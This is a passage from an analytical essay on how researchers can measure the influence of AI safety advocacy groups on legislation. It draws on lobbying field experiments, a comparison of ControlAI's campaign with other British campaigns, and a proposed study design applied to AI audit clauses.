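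The parties found it harder to cooperate as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from disclosure to stronger rules. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants. Democrats may have accepted the first law hoping to build on it, and Republicans hoping that it would be enough. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this explanation, since people can agree that AI is moving too fast and still disagree about what government should do.

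Four cases cannot show how often each trigger matters, and none concerned catastrophic risk. Every bill became law, so the study has no examples of partisan conflict defeating a proposal. But the Idaho case shows why a researcher must control for party as carefully as for opinion. It is sensible to control for which party held the legislature before the campaign began, since the campaign did not cause that, but not for the partisan split in the final vote, which advocates may have changed. If a safety group persuaded a bill's author to drop a clause that would have divided the parties, the Republican votes that followed would be part of the group's influence.

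## Can experiments and comparisons isolate the effect of advocacy?

Controlling for factors such as party and public opinion removes only the confounders that a researcher has thought of and measured. Randomly choosing which legislators a group contacts removes the others too, because the choice doesn't depend on the legislators' party, voters or beliefs.

Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators would vote for a bill anyway. A lobbyist who can choose whom to visit might go mostly to those 60, and would then look very persuasive. If a lottery picks 50 legislators for the lobbyist to visit, about 30 of them should already be supporters, and so should about 30 of the other 50. Say that 36 of the visited legislators and 30 of the others vote for the bill. The estimated effect is

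36/50 − 30/50 = 72% − 60% = 12 percentage points

When a lottery decides which half of the legislators lobbyists visit, the unvisited half shows roughly what the visited half would have done without the lobbying. Measures of preference attainment lack this comparison. Both halves contain about the same number of legislators who would have supported the group's position anyway, so subtracting one half's support from the other's cancels them out. In a small experiment, the lottery may still put several more of these supporters in one half, and statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

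Researchers can also randomise the message, the messenger or the setting. MSUToday's *Ask the expert* describes an experiment in which local officials rated the writer of an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer were more likely to think the writer understood the issue if the email cited a study.

### Do messages from voters change votes?

In 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published an early field experiment on legislators' votes. He worked with a New Hampshire coalition for smoke-free workplaces. Its supporters emailed a random subset of a sample of 120 state legislators, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from an education advocacy group. MSUToday gives the estimated effect as 20 percentage points on critical votes. Each legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*,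 a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, but represented only about 3,000 people.

In a second experiment, in 2011, a consulting firm phoned Michigan voters, described an anti-bullying bill, and put those who were willing through to their own legislator. Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the calls raised support for the bill on the final vote by 11 to 12 percentage points, and that larger numbers of calls had no greater effect.

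Both experiments measured real votes, but on issues that attracted much less attention than AI does now. Bergan expects smaller effects on polarised or heavily publicised issues. Email may also have become less effective. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that 10,000 emails now cost about as much to produce as 100, and that legislators' staff have had to find new ways to handle the volume.

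The vote must also be close for a shift in votes to change whether a bill passes. In California's 80-member Assembly, a 12-point shift is about ten votes. SB 53 got 16 more votes than it needed there, so it would have passed with ten fewer.

*Writing Your Representatives* tries to allow for this by estimating how often a small shift would reverse a result. Its median estimates are that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. They are a useful warning against expecting much from a few letters, but they are very uncertain as forecasts for an AI bill because they extrapolate from two experiments that each covered a single policy.

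### Lobbyists, donors and access

Field experiments on money have mostly measured access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It described them as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

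The donors got a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff at 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for the constituents. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), so the label mainly affected how senior an official they met.

Kalla and Broockman randomised the label, not the donations, and they acknowledge that offices may have taken the label as a sign that the advocacy group cared more about the bill. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about influence, because Congress never voted on the bill and only nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, at equal rates in the two experimental groups.

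In experiments, professional advocates have influenced legislators less than calls from voters have. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect. In a Southern state, an advocate for veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in person, each on 4 of 16 bills. The legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were assigned to hear about, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the estimated effect was −1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That rules out the 5-point gain that a similar experiment with a legislative staffer had found in the same legislature a year earlier.

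In the new experiment, a nonpartisan staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. The evidence is weak, because the staffer happened to get two especially popular bills in the lottery. Adjusting for that cuts the staffer's effect to 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

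The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any legislators did, whether or not they received the lobbyists' material. Tweets are a poor test of influence, since a legislator can vote for a programme without tweeting about it.

The setting of a meeting may affect how well lobbying works. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) studied an experiment by a lobbying firm and found that officials became more likely to publicly support the firm's position when lobbyists met them outside the office. According to Camp and colleagues, support rose by 12 points when lobbyists took legislative staff to dinner, while lobbying staff in the capitol had no clear effect.

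| Experiment | What the lottery decided | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | Which legislators supporters wrote to | Votes | +20 points |
| Michigan calls | Which legislators voters rang | Votes | +11 to 12 points |
| Donors and Congress | Whether the request mentioned donations | Access to the member or chief of staff | +10 points |
| Veterans' bills | Whom an advocate briefed, and on which bills | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points (could be zero) |
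| Education funding (three experiments) | Who received a lobbyist's material | Tweets | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 points (could all be zero) |
| Social lobbying | Whom lobbyists took to dinner | Public support | +12 points |

These experiments tend to leave out the most influential people. The college lobbyists excluded party leaders from the lottery because they could not risk leaving them uncontacted. A frontier AI law may depend on one governor, the bill's author and a committee chair, who are too few to divide randomly into lobbied and unlobbied groups for a meaningful comparison.

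### Does lobbying work before the vote?

All four experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* also began after the bills were drafted. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) looked at earlier stages using records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups must disclose which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups opposed it. It did not seem to win votes in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

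This fits the experiments, since lobbyists could be poor at changing minds and still be good at getting a bill scheduled or keeping it off the schedule. But the lobbying was not randomly assigned, and groups may support bills they already expect to move forward, which would make their support look more effective than it is. The estimate for opposition could be wrong in either direction. Groups have little reason to fight a bill that is already likely to fail, so the study may understate what opposition achieves. But costly or badly written bills may attract opponents and fail anyway, in which case the study would overstate it.

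The same kind of records could help researchers study AI safety groups, which have lobbied in Nebraska. A researcher could compare the AI bills these groups supported with similar technology bills they ignored.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

Advocates who cannot run an experiment sometimes compare their campaign with others. Working with a co-author, lgonza (2026), a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, evaluated ControlAI's campaign to recruit UK parliamentarians. The campaign began in December 2024 with about three staff and no parliamentary contacts. By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The statement mentions the risk of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

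The evaluators compared this record with eight British campaigns. Seven sought support from national politicians or local councillors, and one, by Greenpeace, collected pledges from voters. The table covers the campaigns aimed at parliamentarians. Its last two columns show rates calculated from the evaluators' figures.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Period | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
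|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8 to 33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2 to 3 |
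| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1 to 2 |

ControlAI clearly recruited quickly. It is less certain that it was more efficient than Zero Hour, which had one or two parliamentary staff and would have been the more efficient campaign with only one. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited much faster, signing up 1,152 local councillors in two months, though councillors are easier to recruit than MPs.

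The periods are also hard to compare. A new campaign can start with the politicians most likely to agree, while an average over 15 or 40 years includes the slower work that follows. ControlAI's request may also be less demanding than the evaluators rate it, because ControlAI asks Britain to carry out "its promise to introduce binding regulation", and endorsing an existing promise is easier than backing a new policy.

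The evaluators disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, that the two organizations collaborate, and that ControlAI could comment on a draft. Torchbearer Community says one of its tools helped send 140,000 messages to lawmakers in a joint effort with ControlAI. Much of the data came from ControlAI's staff and its own impact report. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but an evaluator without those ties might have been slower to conclude that further funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk.

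Collecting signatures is also far from changing the law, as the evaluators acknowledge. They note that The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, while ControlAI's campaign had produced two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it and ControlAI helped draft it, but the House of Commons had yet to consider it when the evaluation appeared. ControlAI had mostly met backbenchers, who rarely control what becomes law. The AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI.

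The other campaigns also don't show what would have happened without ControlAI. About 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians it met later signed, but politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more receptive than those who decline. The evaluators argue that ControlAI must have been a major cause, because Britain is the only country where parliamentarians have acknowledged the risk so publicly. That is plausible, but Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which may have made its parliamentarians more willing to listen.

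ControlAI could test its influence with a waiting list, since three people cannot brief about 1,400 parliamentarians at once. Suppose that it invited a random 700 first, and that six months later 60 of them had signed, compared with 10 of the 700 still waiting. The invitations would have produced about 50 signatures. The comparison has to include everyone invited, not just those who accepted, or the problem of receptive politicians returns. (These numbers are invented.)

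### Why three laws are too few

Comparing states seems a more direct way to study laws. Suppose that safety groups campaigned hard in ten states, including California, New York and Illinois, the three that passed frontier AI laws. If the campaigns made no difference and every state was equally likely to pass a law, the chance that all three laws would be in those ten states is

(10/50) × (9/49) × (8/48) = 0.6%

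This looks like strong evidence that the campaigns worked. But the three states are also among the ten with the largest populations, so the same calculation "shows" that population caused the laws. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need states of similar size and politics, half with a campaign and half without. There would be very few of them:

| Similar states | Laws passed in states with a campaign | Probability of a record at least this good by chance |
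|---|---|---|
| 6 states, 3 laws | 3 of 3 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 6 states, 3 laws | 2 of 3 | 10/20 = 50% |
| 8 states, 4 laws | 4 of 4 | 1/70 = 1% |
| 8 states, 4 laws | 3 of 4 | 17/70 = 24% |

One exception is enough to make the record unconvincing. The record is even weaker because New York borrowed from California's law when writing its own, so the laws are not independent.

Researchers can get larger samples by studying bills. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) did this for climate policy in California over two decades. Researchers can also study legislators, though even a whole chamber is a modest sample. With 60 legislators in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so an effect the size of Michigan's could easily be missed. Testing several bills at once helps, as in the veterans experiment,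 which had 1,296 combinations of legislator and bill. Fellowship programmes could hold a lottery among offices that want a fellow.

Experiments on amendments may suit the AI safety movement best, because much of its work is on the wording of bills. Suppose that a group has 20 useful edits to a bill and sends a random 10 to the author's staff. If the final text includes 5 of the edits it sent and 2 of those it withheld, the estimated influence is 3 edits. Even if sending the edits had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur 17% of the time, so the group would have to repeat the experiment on several bills. It would also have to withhold edits it thought were good, which many advocates would refuse to do.

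### Spillovers and ethics

All these designs assume that contacting one office does not affect another, but legislators and their staff talk to each other. Suppose that support starts at 50% and lobbying raises it to 70% among the legislators a group contacts, who then persuade some colleagues, raising support among the rest to 60%. The experiment will show an effect of 10 points when the true effect on the contacted legislators was 20, and it will not measure the effect on their colleagues.

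There is little evidence on how large such spillovers are. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed an experiment that gave New Mexico legislators data on opinion in their districts before a budget vote. He concluded that the total effect was about twice the original estimate, because the information had spread between legislators with similar views. *Models, Methods and Network Topology* (2016) repeated that conclusion. Coppock then published a correction, explaining that a coding error had treated all legislators as equally similar. The corrected results did not provide enough evidence of spillovers.

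One remedy is to randomise whole groups of people who talk to one another. 50CAN describes a trial that assigned 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin to either a campaign against under-age drinking or no campaign. Organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years, and the campaign changed the practices of local police and alcohol sellers. An AI safety group could assign whole committees instead of individual offices. But this leaves fewer units to compare, and former colleagues on different committees may still talk to one another.

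Experimenting on officials also raises ethical questions, since the public has to live with any law that results. Bergan's emails may have affected two pivotal votes. Some experiments deceive their subjects. In one that 50CAN describes, researchers sent 4,859 legislators requests for information under names chosen to sound white or Black. These requests took up staff time that real constituents could have used.

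Kalla and Broockman avoided deception by using real donors, who knew that CREDO might reveal their donations, and real meetings about a real bill. The congressional offices did not know about the experiment, and telling them would probably have changed their behavior. In the studies by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists did their ordinary work on bills that mattered to their clients, and a university ethics office judged the risk minimal.

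Using a lottery to choose which legislators to contact is easiest to defend when a group cannot reach them all, because it changes who hears from the group first without reducing how many do. It is harder to justify just before a close vote. Advocates who believe a bill could help prevent a catastrophe will not want to skip half the undecided legislators to get a better estimate of advocacy's effect.

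## Which method suits a small, well-networked movement?

Advocates will rarely agree to leave half the undecided legislators alone, so most evidence about the AI safety movement has to come from decisions that nobody randomised. For these, process tracing is the best single method. The movement has taken part in too few decisions for most statistics to be useful, and when it wants the same clause as an AI company, only evidence about how the clause came about can separate the two. But process tracing depends on drafts and emails that people may never release, and one well-documented case may not be typical. The other methods fill some of these gaps and have their own:

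| Method | Why it suits this movement | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference attainment | One law has many clauses to score, and the results of quiet lobbying appear in the text | Whether the movement, a company or public opinion caused the result; demands that groups dropped before anyone recorded them |
| Process tracing | It works with few decisions and can separate allies | Conversations that left no record; how typical the case is |
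| Attributed influence | Participants know about private talks | Work that respondents never saw; mistakes that friends and former colleagues share |
| Network mapping | Public records of jobs and grants help a researcher decide whom to interview | Whether any tie changed a decision |
| Experiments | A lottery isolates the effect of a briefing or a message | Governors and bill authors, who are too few to randomise; effects that take years |
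| Comparing states | The laws and voting records already exist | Differences in party, opinion and size, which three laws are too few to separate |
| Comparing spending | Federal records cover much of the campaign money | Legislators who change course because they fear future spending |

The main weakness of a survey in this field is that most people know each other, though that might also make a survey seem the natural choice. Albareda and colleagues found that European Commission officials saw groups as more influential if they regarded them as policy insiders. A movement whose former staff work in government could therefore get high ratings partly because officials find it familiar.

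The movement has also changed quickly. It had little campaign money when California passed SB 53 in 2025. By the time Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, Public First had spent about $15 million on a single congressional primary. Pooling the two laws would average over two quite different actors, so analysing 2026 separately is safer.

### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Political scientist Steven Teles and policy researcher Mark Schmitt doubt that any formal method can measure the influence of advocacy. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they argue that evaluating advocacy is a craft that relies on trained judgement. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both spent many years and a great deal of money, and both won business support. Congress passed health reform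 in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference "may have been mainly a function of dumb luck".

They conclude that funders should judge organisations by how well they adapt to events, over the longest feasible period. Short evaluations can mislead. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began a large campaign against smoking in 1991 but saw little progress towards its goals until after 1996. An evaluator in 1995 would probably have called the campaign a failure.

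Long periods make claims of influence hard to refute. If a bill passes, its advocates can take the credit. If it fails, they can say that they prepared the ground for a later one, and if nothing happens for ten years, that they kept the issue alive. Supporters of the AI safety movement can say that their work on SB 1047 prepared the ground for SB 53, and they may well be right. But if advocates could claim influence whatever the outcome, the outcome isn't evidence that they had any.

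Teles and Schmitt could reply that they were advising funders, who have to choose whom to support even when nobody can prove what works. They are as sceptical about victories as about defeats. In *A shield not a sword*, Firetail's interview about the article, Teles said people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". Their approach is reasonable for choosing grants, but a claim that the movement changed a law needs stronger evidence.

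Teles and Schmitt's approach also needs judges who know the key people well, and in a small movement such judges tend to have a stake in the answer. Both writers warn that leaders with close personal links rate one another too generously. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, hired Caleb Watney to oversee its work on US AI policy, among other things. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank working on AI and other subjects, which Coefficient had supported early on. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), published by Coefficient, credited the think tank with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". That may be accurate, but Coefficient was praising its own grantee and its new employee's previous work.

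Coefficient has long known that these judgements are hard. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was already working with Teles on philanthropy's role in politics (GiveWell, 2013). Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell, concluded that the largest policy effects claimed for philanthropy were generally the hardest to evaluate.

Other evaluators want more structure. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* sets out a method developed by the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group and several partners. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only through long practice in fairly regular environments. Politics is seldom that regular, so the consultants score nine conditions for success, such as having a powerful champion inside government, from 1 to 5. They score each condition twice before the campaign starts, first as it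 stands and then as they expect it to be after the campaign.

One forecast for an American state put the chance of a stronger renewable energy requirement at about 90% if a foundation made its grants. It attributed 50 percentage points of that to the groups the grants would fund, which implies a 40% chance without them. A funder can check the 90% figure by making many such forecasts and seeing whether about nine in ten come true. It can't check the 40% figure this way because it made the grants. Forecasts for proposals that the funder rejected would help, as long as nobody else funded those proposals.

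Three evaluators for the Walton Family Foundation also argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review for setting measures in advance. But such measures can easily measure attention instead of policy, as their own example shows. They evaluated a research report on teachers by its press coverage, its downloads and a citation by the US education secretary. Teles told Firetail that counting downloads can produce "vanity metrics".

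Even so, choosing measures in advance is a real improvement. In an exchange with evaluators, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt criticised a planning guide that offered 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts to choose from. They objected that it disguises judgement as rigour. A further problem arises if the evaluator chooses after the campaign. If each of 43 independent measures had a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one would improve is

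1 − 0.95⁴³ = 89%

An evaluator who was free to choose afterwards could nearly always find some sign of success.

### Should researchers combine methods?

Dür recommends combining methods so that their errors offset one another. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, give a mathematical argument for combining methods when a researcher does not know which to trust. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One of three methods always gives the right answer, and the other two guess. A researcher who picks one method at random will be right half the time. One who goes with the majority, and picks at random when all three disagree, will be right 9 times in 16, or 56%.

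Methods for studying influence answer different questions, but this argument assumes they answer the same one. Preference attainment measures success, a survey measures reputation, and researchers use process tracing to look for causes. Oeri and colleagues therefore unsurprisingly found no common trend between organisations' reputations and their preference attainment. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, so taking a majority vote makes little sense.

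The argument also assumes that the methods' errors are independent. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much shared error would cancel the benefit of combining methods. Suppose that three methods are each right 70% of the time about whether a group had influence. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict will be right 93% of the time. If two of them rely on the same witnesses and always agree, this falls to 84%. If all three do, it falls to 70%, which is no better than using one method.

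In AI policy, there is a serious risk that different methods will rely on the same witnesses. The people who answer a survey about SB 53 may also be the people a researcher interviews for process tracing. Many of them have worked together or have the same funder, so agreement among them would prove little.

Combining methods also takes time, and Dür acknowledges that each additional method leaves less of it for process tracing, which means fewer cases. But it can be done on a small scale. In a master's thesis on the European Media Freedom Act, *Policy making, at the crossroads of public interest and corporate needs*, Ghodsy (2025) combined preference attainment, reputation and process tracing. Groups with more money were more visible but no more successful, a difference that a study of reputation alone could have missed. The thesis covers only one law, so its findings may not apply to others.

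There is a strong case for combining the methods if each is used for a different task. Researchers can use scores to choose which clauses to study, process tracing to test what caused them, and a survey to find out what the documents leave out. They can then investigate any disagreement between the methods. For example, if a group scores well but nobody credits it with influence, it may have been lucky or it may have worked quietly, and dated drafts could show which.

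### A study in seven steps

A combined study of the movement could work as follows.

1. Fix the boundary. The researcher uses the narrow definition of the movement, and records Anthropic and the populists separately. Groups that later close stay on the list, because removing them would make the movement look more successful than it was.

2. Record positions before decisions. Because public letters are an unreliable guide to what a group wants, each group gives a university a sealed, ranked list of its demands before the legislative session, and the researcher opens it afterwards.

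3. List every relevant decision, including defeats, vetoes and bills that died in committee. Dür points out that official lists omit proposals that lobbyists blocked before publication, so the researcher also asks legislators' staff and the groups about ideas that never became bills.

4. Score the clauses blind. One person rates how strict each clause is, another rates the groups' demands with the names removed, and a third matches the two. Anyone who follows AI policy would recognise SB 53, so the coders should come from another field.

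5. Choose cases for process tracing by a rule. The researcher takes clauses on which the movement wanted something different from its allied companies, and on which the public either disagreed with it or had no view. The researcher then draws equal numbers of wins and losses at random.

6. Survey opponents as well as allies. Before the vote, respondents estimate the chance that a clause will pass with a group's involvement and without it. The researcher uses a map of jobs and grants to find respondents with close ties, and treats them as one source.

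7. Publish in advance what would count against influence, and set a date for the final review. Advocates may argue that their work needs until 2030 to take effect, but they can't ask for another five years once 2030 arrives.

The choice of score in step 4 matters for groups with radical demands. Dür describes an alternative, paired comparisons, which credits whichever of two actors had a position closer to the decision. When researchers applied it to the 1992 UN climate convention, the United States appeared much less influential than the EU and Japan. Dür suggests this may be because the method penalises extreme positions. ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, would lose nearly every comparison even if it had made a law much stricter. The gain score avoids this problem by measuring how far the decision moved from the reversion point.

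Researchers also need to define influence before they see the results. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, and the forum helped move decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because its influence concerned only technical questions. Much of the AI safety movement's work is also technical, so two researchers who define influence differently could agree on all the facts about an AI law and reach opposite conclusions about the movement's influence.

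The strongest objection to the design is that studying only disputed clauses may exclude the movement's greatest successes. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that people trained by one of its grantees hold a significant share of the safety jobs at some leading companies and public bodies. If those employees persuade a company to support a safety rule, the company and the movement will agree on that clause, and the selection rule will exclude it. The researcher should therefore also trace a few agreed clauses to find out when and why the company came to support them.

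### Testing the design on outside audits

The requirement for outside audits is a good test of the design because California dropped it in 2025 and Illinois adopted it in 2026. The test would cover at least six decisions across four bills, of which only Illinois's SB 315 became law with the requirement intact. A researcher who looked only at Illinois would find a single attempt that succeeded.

The researcher next needs to know how much each group wanted audits at the time of each decision. The public record does not show this for SB 53, because the sponsors did not ask for audits in their July letter. A private list of priorities from June 2025 would help. If the Secure AI Project had ranked audits near the bottom of that list, their removal would be weak evidence that the group lacked influence.

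The blind coders would need the audit text from every version of each bill to score the clauses. They would compare when the audits start, who chooses the auditor, what the auditor must judge, and how much of the result the company must publish.

The Illinois audits would probably fail the selection rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, and voters may well like audits, though only a poll about audits could confirm this. The narrower question of what the auditor has to judge is more promising. The Secure AI Project's Scott Wisor wants auditors to evaluate the risks themselves, not just whether a company follows its own safety plan. Anthropic may resist this, given its objections to the auditors in SB 1047, and few voters are likely to have a view on the difference.

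The next audit bill could therefore be a better test than any past bill, and researchers could start collecting evidence before anyone drafts it. They would need dated drafts of the bill, emails between the groups and the bill's author, and company letters. They would also need state campaign finance records, because legislators might support audits to attract Public First's money or oppose audits for fear that Leading the Future would spend against them. The survey should include TechNet, Anthropic, OpenAI, the author's staff and the governor's office.

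These results would support a claim that a safety group influenced the clause:

- The group's draft contained the stronger audit duty before any official or company proposed it, and the bill used the group's distinctive wording.
- Legislators kept the duty after companies asked them to remove it.
- Opponents who took part in the talks credited the group.

These would weaken it:

- A legislator or committee had proposed the duty before hearing from the group.
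- Officials who took part said before the vote that the clause was just as likely to pass without the group.
- Similar duties appeared in bills on which no safety group had worked.

The history of SB 53 may be some evidence against the movement's influence. If no safety group asked for the bill's audit clause, even privately, audit requirements can get into a bill without the movement's direct help, and some might have appeared in Illinois anyway. However, the committee that added the clause had cited New York's RAISE Act, which the Secure AI Project had backed, so the movement may have influenced California indirectly. Emails from the committee's staff could show whether a safety group had pointed them to the New York bill.

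The researcher should also decide in advance how to handle mixed or missing evidence. One sensible rule is to give a dated draft more weight than anyone's later recollection. Another is that if no drafts survive and the governor's staff refuse to talk, the researcher reports being unable to tell whether the group had influence, instead of treating the missing evidence as a sign either way.
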